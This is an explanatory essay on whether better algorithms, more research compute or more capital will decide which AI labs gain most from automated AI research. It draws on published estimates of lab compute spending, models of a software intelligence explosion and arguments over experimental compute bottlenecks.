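# Whether algorithms, compute or capital decide who gains from automated AI research

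## What automated research needs, and which companies have it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems for AI development tasks that human researchers used to do, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Several companies now use it daily. It should help each of them build its next model faster, but not necessarily by the same amount. An automated researcher needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. A company needs money for both, and even the one with the most capable model may have to rent its chips from a competitor.

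### What AI now does inside a lab

A frontier lab is a company or division that trains the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of its work happens before it trains the model that customers use. Researchers think of a change, such as a new architecture or a different mixture of training data, and try it on a small model. Changes that help go on to larger tests. After months of this, the lab starts one long training run using the changes that still help. The main stages of that run are pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error on tasks.

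The change is easiest to measure in coding. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, applied several standard economic models to the figure. In all of them, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. That result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

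AI has also moved into research work that takes more judgement. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had little room left to improve on the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared what its model, Claude, and the human researcher would do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

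In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the word does need care, because people still supervised the work. The ratings behind the estimate also came from Anthropic's own models, so Claude models were in effect grading how much of the job Claude had done. Lenient grading could easily inflate the 26%, but it would not so easily explain the rise from under 1% in six months, unless the grading changed during that time.

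Some outside evidence comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the speed-up to AI, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic, at least, thinks some of what it knows would help a rival a good deal, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes it as saying that it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

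All these figures describe one lab. They show how far automation has gone there, and nothing about who is ahead in it.

### The inputs

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues model how automated AI research improves the AI that carries it out. In their model, this research still needs human researchers, as well as data and computing capacity, or compute. Compute is used in three different ways.

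Experimental compute is the chips used to test research ideas. Inference compute is the chips that run a model after training, either for paying customers or for the lab itself, which uses the model as an automated researcher. Training compute is the computation used to train a given model. Money pays for all three, as well as for researchers and data.

A shortage of experimental compute, inference compute or research taste can waste the other two. Without enough compute for experiments, automated researchers produce ideas faster than the lab can test them. Without enough inference compute, the lab can run only a few automated researchers, however good the model is. And if the models lack what people in the field call taste, a sense of which ideas are worth testing, the lab can run a million copies and still have to wait for its human staff to choose the experiments.

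A chip that serves customers could usually run experiments instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out an exception. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models from their own data centres. A lab earns money from the chips there but may have no operational control over them, so it may be unable to move them to research.

### How a lab divides its compute

In 2024, OpenAI spent heavily on research as well as on training models and serving them, the two expenses people usually think of. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, began with figures OpenAI had shown investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only part of the bill because OpenAI spread that cost over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the figure to $2 billion, and added the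 $3 billion for training to estimate that research and development cost $5 billion.

It then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The low figures give about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion, so this is a loose estimate. For the other models, it based its estimates on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The total for all the models was roughly $500 million.

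About 26% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to serving users, 7% to training the models it released, and 67% to everything else, including experiments, generating artificial training data, and models it never released. The investor figures included projections for the last quarter of the year and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, but neither seems likely to change these shares much.

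One company's spending in one year may not be typical. Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), went public in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for both in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final training runs | Left for everything else |
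|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

Although the shares are similar, OpenAI had over twenty times as much money left for exploration as Z.ai. Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on exploration, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and most of MiniMax's difference comes from one family of video models whose training cost is uncertain. The figures also measure spending in dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

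The best available estimate of how AI labs divide their compute in 2026 comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he said the typical lab uses 50% for research, 10% for development (training the actual models) and 40% for inference. He didn't explain how he derived these figures, but one example is consistent with the development share. The industry measures compute by the electrical power that the chips draw. Patel said that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos took under 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had around two gigawatts, so the run used at most about a tenth of its compute. He argued that Anthropic could hardly have used all its compute on a single run anyway, because clusters in different places are hard to coordinate.

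He expects these proportions to change, with labs giving customers a shrinking share because their best models are worth more to the labs as researchers than as products. He also thinks the line between research and training will blur, and that training may take more of the total.

### Effective compute

Effective compute, *A* × *T*, measures the combined contribution of ideas and chips to a model, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. It is the amount of computation that the old methods would have needed to produce the model. Doubling *A* halves the training compute a lab needs to reach a given capability.

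Suppose one lab finds training methods that are three times as efficient and keeps using the same chips, while its rival keeps the old methods and trains with three times the compute. Both have tripled their effective compute, and at first nobody could tell from the models which lab had done which. A lab that did both would increase its effective compute ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of its rival's training compute would need algorithms roughly two and a half years ahead to match that rival. This is a rough guide at best, because GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and an improvement can save more compute at one scale than at another.

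The equivalence between better methods and more chips also weakens over time. Tripling the number of chips costs roughly three times as much each time, while a better method can be reused for almost nothing. But a departing researcher can take knowledge of a method with them. The company keeps its chips, and between training runs it can use them to run experiments or serve paying customers.

### Who has what

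Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, and OpenAI owned no significant amount in 2024. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic lost $567 million that quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing. The company attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation scheme and $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, which costs far more than the same compute on multi-year contracts. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is some thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter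 rate. Both labs are also starting to build for themselves, OpenAI with its own chips and Anthropic with chips bought from Google. Patel estimates that each will have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about two at the start. That increase would be some 30% of all the compute added in the year.

The hyperscalers are the very large owners of cloud services and data centres, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They own their compute and also run AI labs. Google is the clearest example of how a company can benefit from both. Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models, while Anthropic, a direct competitor, has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, so Google gains whether Gemini or Claude wins. Microsoft and Amazon have so far mattered more as suppliers of compute, Microsoft to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. Meta builds data centres before it has a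 customer for them. So does SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and behaves like a hyperscaler, though it is not usually listed as one. As Patel describes it, once the chips are running, the owner can use them for its own models or sell the capacity to whoever is most desperate for it.

A third group has good researchers but few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls these labs "compute-poor" and puts their compute at about a tenth of the leaders'. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A tenth may now be too high, since Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, and five gigawatts is at least 25 times that. Compute-poor labs try to compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

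The chip suppliers sell to everyone else. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make the memory. These suppliers have little stake in which lab gets ahead, as long as the labs keep bidding against one another. Google is also partly a chip supplier, since it sells its own chips to Anthropic.

### Two loops and four answers

In the software loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI without any new chips. Progress accelerates if each round of improvement more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next, and otherwise peters out.

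In the revenue loop, better AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which makes better AI. This is slower than improving algorithms, because data centres take time to build, but it can relieve a shortage of chips that better algorithms might not.

People who expect the software loop to dominate think the lab with the best algorithms will gain most, because its automated researchers will widen its lead even over rivals with more hardware. Others think experiments limit research more than ideas do, so the advantage goes to whoever has the most compute to run them. Epoch AI leans towards this view and judges compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Patel expects the labs that earn the most revenue per megawatt to gain, because they can outbid everyone else for more power. A fourth view favours companies that can fund data centres from their own balance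 sheets. They can build before any customer has signed, then either keep the chips for their own labs or rent them out at a price they set.

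## The view that the best algorithms win

A lab can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it, but it usually has to wait for a new data centre before it can add chips. The view that the best algorithms win rests on this difference in speed. The software loop would magnify the difference, and a rival with more hardware could fall hopelessly behind before its next data centre opened.

The extreme form of the loop is a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that comes from software alone and brings years of advances in months or less.

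### The software loop, step by step

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in a report from the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a lab that builds an AI system able to do every task in AI research and then gets no more chips.

The first effect is a huge increase in research labour. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so after training, a lab can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that a lab could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first copies might be inefficient. If a copy needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

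Better algorithms make AI research labour cheaper by getting more of it from the same compute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the amount of AI labour as *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the compute devoted to research and *A* is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. Doubling *A* therefore doubles the amount of AI labour without any new chips.

But ideas also get harder to find, which works against this. Eth and Davidson illustrate the two opposing effects with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher that produces one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

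| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if ideas get much harder | Time taken | Papers needed if ideas get a little harder | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

The workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so progress speeds up only if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last. If it takes three times as many, progress slows down. If it takes only 1.5 times as many, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, and efficiency would mathematically become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the process well before then.

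Outside the toy model, the key number is the return to software research, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. The next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days if *r* is 3, and 41, 55 and 74 days if *r* is 0.7. Even in the slower case, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

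The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised this to between 1 and 4 because the estimate leaves out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in those years had steadily growing computing power, which a lab with a fixed number of chips would not have. The tipping point is in the middle of that range.

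Training time could also slow the loop, since a new model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a lab can spend part of each improvement on shorter runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the lab could cut the length of the run to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Runs can't keep getting shorter forever, though. Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. But growth can still be faster than exponential if that time doesn't shrink towards zero, and a lab doesn't need infinite growth to beat its rivals.

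### How fast the loop might run

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the loop many times with different assumptions. They start from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900 but progress by far less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden used a simple economic model to estimate a 15-fold speed-up, approximately, then chose a median of 8 after comparing that result with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates.

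| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace of progress doubles if parallel labour doubles, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden reached their median *r* of 1.2 by adjusting the same 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it to 2.8 to allow for new capabilities and raised it to 4 to include improvements after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would not grow, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Several of these adjustments are little more than informed guesses, and a slightly larger cut at any stage would have put the median below 1.

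In about 60% of the simulations, the loop produced at least three years of AI progress in one year, and in about 20% it produced at least ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software and half to compute. With compute fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years of total progress in one year means six years of software progress.

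At the median values, little of this comes from the feedback loop. In the model, each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. With a *p* of 0.3 and an *r* of 1.2, that is about 0.97, so each doubling is only 3% shorter than the last. The model also lowers *r* steadily as software nears its limits. About a sixth of the way there, *r* falls below 1, and each doubling then takes longer than the last. The initial eightfold jump in the pace of software progress matters much more. A lab that kept up that pace for a year would make eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress.

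A rival would presumably get a similar jump when it automated its own research. If it did so six months after the leader, the leader would by then be about three and a half years of software progress further ahead. But with *r* near 1, the gap would then stop growing. A lead can keep widening by itself only if *r* is well above 1.

### Cheaper researchers and new tasks

Both Forethought reports measure AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

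Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already handles. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An algorithm that halves the compute a coding agent needs lets the lab run twice as many agents, but if humans still have to choose the experiments, the agents will wait for them. An algorithm that lets AI choose the experiments removes the wait, but the same chips then have to cover more of the work. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement come fast enough.

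Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Each doubling automates roughly 60% of the work that still needs a human. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1.

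Efficiency barely meets its condition, with a value of 1.07. Each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress could slow if that figure were below 2. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held in 49% of draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and the model leaves out experimental compute, so the figure is not a forecast. The finding that efficiency is usually the weaker condition is more robust.

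### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain an acceleration with no growth in chips or staff. They define the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

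Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles (6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, which may not hold if some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones.

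The remaining term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra ECI point has to make research at least about 15% more productive. Over 4.5 points, that roughly doubles research effort. This is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the observed gain is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half. Even this is probably an overestimate, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research.

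The recent figure is higher than the average, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It probably wouldn't have allowed this if the models weren't useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17%, already over the threshold.

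The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates software progress at around tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold. Using tenfold instead of threefold roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the observed 9% would exceed. Using twofold raises it to about 24%. Research inputs may be growing faster than threefold now that labs run so many coding agents, which would also raise the threshold. In a METR note, *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

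### Two labs

Of the two labs with equal effective compute, the algorithm lab has three times the algorithmic efficiency and the chip lab has three times the chips. Suppose that both have now fully automated their research and that only cognitive labour limits it. This sets aside the objection that researchers also need chips for experiments, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines.

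By Ord's formula, each lab has also tripled its AI labour, so they start out equal. The chip lab then moves ahead because it can still find the easier ideas, which the algorithm lab has already used up. This counts against the view that the best algorithms win. In the version of the toy model where progress speeds up, the chip lab needs 2 papers for its next doubling and the algorithm lab needs about 3.8, so with equal labour the chip lab finishes in roughly half the time.

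The algorithm lab therefore needs an advantage that the chip lab can't match by running more copies of its AI, and a more capable AI could be one. If only the algorithm lab's AI can choose good experiments, the chip lab's extra copies will be of limited use. The chip lab might catch up by training a larger model, since Tadepalli attributes over half of the growth in time horizons to compute, but that takes time.

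The other possible advantage is a head start. When algorithmic efficiency triples every year, having three times the chips is equivalent to being a year ahead in algorithms. If automation makes algorithmic progress eight times as fast, the same chip advantage is equivalent to a lead of only about six and a half weeks. A lab that automated its research two months before a rival with three times the chips could cancel out that hardware advantage before the rival started automating. Ord expects a faster loop to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

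All this assumes that the leader can keep its advantage to itself. Whitfill doubts this in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, arguing that if OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up the revenue from selling it. Keeping the methods secret may be harder, because some ideas are easy to copy once people know they work.

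Leaks would hurt a small lab most. *Capital and industry* argues that established companies would scale up a newcomer's breakthrough faster than the newcomer could build comparable compute. That is a much bigger problem for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has bet on research, than for a lab that already has good algorithms and plenty of chips.

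## The view that the most research compute wins

So far, the comparison between the algorithm lab and the chip lab has left out the chips that both need to test their researchers' ideas. The chip lab has three times as many. On this view, that advantage is decisive, because automation will give every leading lab more ideas than it can test.

Machine learning researchers can seldom predict whether a new architecture or mixture of data will help, so they train a model and look at the result. AI can take over the thinking and the coding, but the training still requires chips. As ideas get harder to find, each advance takes more experiments, so even a lab that ran every experiment perfectly would slow down if it never got more chips.

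Computer chess has the best records of how testing leads to progress. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test each proposed change, so the number of tests behind its progress is known. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, doubling the total number of tests made the program about 78% more efficient. But the margin of error doesn't rule out a full doubling of efficiency, and lessons from a chess program may not carry over to language models.

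### Signs of a shortage

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company's chip supply had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

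A security measure at OpenAI provides cleaner evidence. On August 7, the company restricted where its researchers could run Astra, its newest model, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to the same kind of work on other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though these figures don't show how useful those experiments were.

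The speed-up at Anthropic may also owe more to chips than first appeared. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Allowing for the extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, so the exact share is uncertain.

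Some evidence goes against this view. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on much faster chips. An AI reviewer's score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, because the agent's experiments were badly designed and better hardware couldn't fix that. So the case for compute applies only once a lab's automated researchers are good at choosing experiments. The first lab to reach that point could still gain a lot from its algorithms.

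### What unlimited labour would achieve

How much a shortage of chips holds back research depends on how easily labour can replace them. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution function:

*Y* = [*wK*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is research output, or the pace of software progress. *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour (human and AI), and *w* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. *ρ* equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm minimising its costs changes its ratio of labour to compute when their relative price changes by 1%. Extra labour can raise output without limit if *σ* is 1 or more, but if *σ* is below 1, output has a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

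Suppose *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 today, the weights are equal, and *σ* is 0.7, so *ρ* is about −0.43. If the lab multiplies its labour by ten, *L*^*ρ* falls to 0.37. The average of 1 and 0.37 is about 0.69, and raising that to the power of 1/*ρ*, or −2.33, gives about 2.4 times the original research output. As labour grows indefinitely, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and the sum in the brackets approaches 0.5, so output cannot exceed 0.5^−2.33, or about 5. Tripling compute triples that limit to about 15.

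By the same formula, a lab needs 5.4 times the labour to double its output. That is close to the guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers working five times as fast would double the pace of AI progress. The post gives a figure of about eight for a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and infers about forty from Anthropic's own estimate. Forty would fit an elasticity of about 0.5, at which even unlimited labour would barely double output. The comparison is rough because the post's figures are for faster researchers and cover all AI progress, including hardware.

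Suppose automation gives the two labs equal AI labour, 900 times that of a human research staff, which is the increase Davidson and Houlden assumed. The table shows each lab's output relative to what the human staff would produce with the algorithm lab's chips.

| Elasticity, *σ* | Ceiling for the algorithm lab | Algorithm lab's output | Chip lab's output | Chip lab's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
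| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 times |
| 0.7 | 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 24 | 2.3 times |
| 1 | none | 30 | 52 | 1.7 times |

The chip lab does more research in every row. At an elasticity of 0.7, the algorithm lab would gain only 3% from doubling its AI labour again. Even in the last row, which has no ceiling, the chip lab does 1.7 times as much research. Compute could therefore decide who comes out ahead in a software intelligence explosion even if it doesn't stop one.

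The figures in the table hold only if the algorithm lab's better methods don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If those methods cut it to a third, the two labs would be level again.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

The figure of 0.7 is Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* acknowledges that there is no good estimate for AI research and uses this one instead. If AI research were similar, a software loop would slow to a stop before it had improved efficiency tenfold.

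Epoch AI gives two further reasons to expect that neither labour nor compute can easily replace the other. First, of the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both at about three- to fourfold a year. That would be an odd coincidence if experiments were unimportant, although it doesn't show how well labour could replace them. Second, researchers have automated parts of their work for decades, with software libraries and later with AI coding tools, and scientific progress did not suddenly accelerate.

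The argument from past automation looks weaker now that METR has found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Still, a doubling is well below the fivefold ceiling. Only a much larger speed-up, at a lab that had added few chips, would show that the ceiling was wrong.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answers Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first questions the elasticity estimate borrowed from economics. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automated research would change that ratio by factors of thousands or more. Their data cover firms that hire more workers, not firms whose workers become cleverer or think faster. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise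 to use whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

Davidson's most direct objection is that the implied speed limit is too low. The economic estimates he cites correspond to ceilings of between 2 and 100 times the current pace of progress. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, and any below 30 somewhat so. He argues that a lab with trillions of superintelligent researchers and no extra chips could stop unpromising experiments early, speed up every piece of its code, and design tests that answer several questions at once. A washing machine factory has much less room for such improvements. He also cites a survey in which the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, which would already exceed a ceiling of five.

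This is a good reason to distrust the number from manufacturing, but the number proposed in its place is based mostly on intuition, because nobody has observed a lab with unlimited talent and a fixed number of chips.

Davidson also argues that labs need chips only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can test twice as many models of a given ability on the same hardware. It might also run smaller experiments and extrapolate from the results. And some improvements need few large experiments. One example is better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work.

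Overall, he puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, or an elasticity of 0.83 to 1. He thinks the difference within that range matters little until labour has grown enormously. By the formula, though, 900 times the labour gives a tenfold speed-up at *ρ* = −0.2 and a thirtyfold speed-up at *ρ* = 0. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware.

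### If experiments have to be large

The formula is symmetric, so with labour fixed, unlimited chips would also raise output only fivefold. Labs have been adding experimental compute faster than staff for years, so under the formula extra chips should by now be adding less and less. Yet labs still compete fiercely for them, which fits the formula poorly.

Defenders of the compute view can avoid this problem by letting *K* stand for the number of experiments close to frontier size, say 1% as large as the lab's biggest training run. The biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has changed far less than the number of chips. This is the strongest form of the view, and several of Davidson's replies fail against it.

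The reply about small experiments fails because it denies the premise. Making experiments more efficient doesn't help either. A lab that doubles its efficiency will normally train a better model on the same chips, and an experiment 1% the size of that training run will still use as much compute as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise says in a note that better algorithms leave the bottleneck in place because they make research and training more efficient in the same proportion.

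The speed-limit reply still partly holds, because better design, fewer mistakes and early stopping would get more out of a large experiment, but researchers could no longer save compute by running smaller ones. The reply about other routes holds for any improvement that researchers can develop without large tests.

Davidson gives one argument against the premise itself. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near frontier size. If the premise were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. However, a single lab may not have had to run fewer of these experiments. If it raised its spending on a final run from $1 million to $100 million, it could have raised its spending on experiments by the same factor and run just as many.

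Whether the chip lab can run more useful experiments than the algorithm lab depends on what makes an experiment big enough to be useful. The chip lab can run three times as many if a method shows its value only above a certain number of chips. The two labs can run the same number if the method shows its value only in a model of a certain capability, because the algorithm lab can train that model with a third of the chips the chip lab needs. They can also run the same number if each experiment has to be a fixed share of the lab's own final run, because the chip lab's final run is three times as large.

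A small lab chasing the leaders has a harder time, because the leaders set the scale of frontier models. At the prices Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, an experiment 1% as large as that model's training run would have cost between $1.3 million and $12 million. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI had left after its final training runs in 2024 would have paid for between 375 and 3,500 such experiments, and Z.ai's $189 million for between 16 and 145. Better research taste might let Z.ai choose its experiments more carefully, but to keep up it would have to be about 24 times as productive with each one.

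It is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow as frontier models do, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity depend on the answer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. Small tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might learn to do it better.

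### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a 900-fold increase in labour, with separate chips to run the AI workers and the usual growth in compute for everything else. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute.

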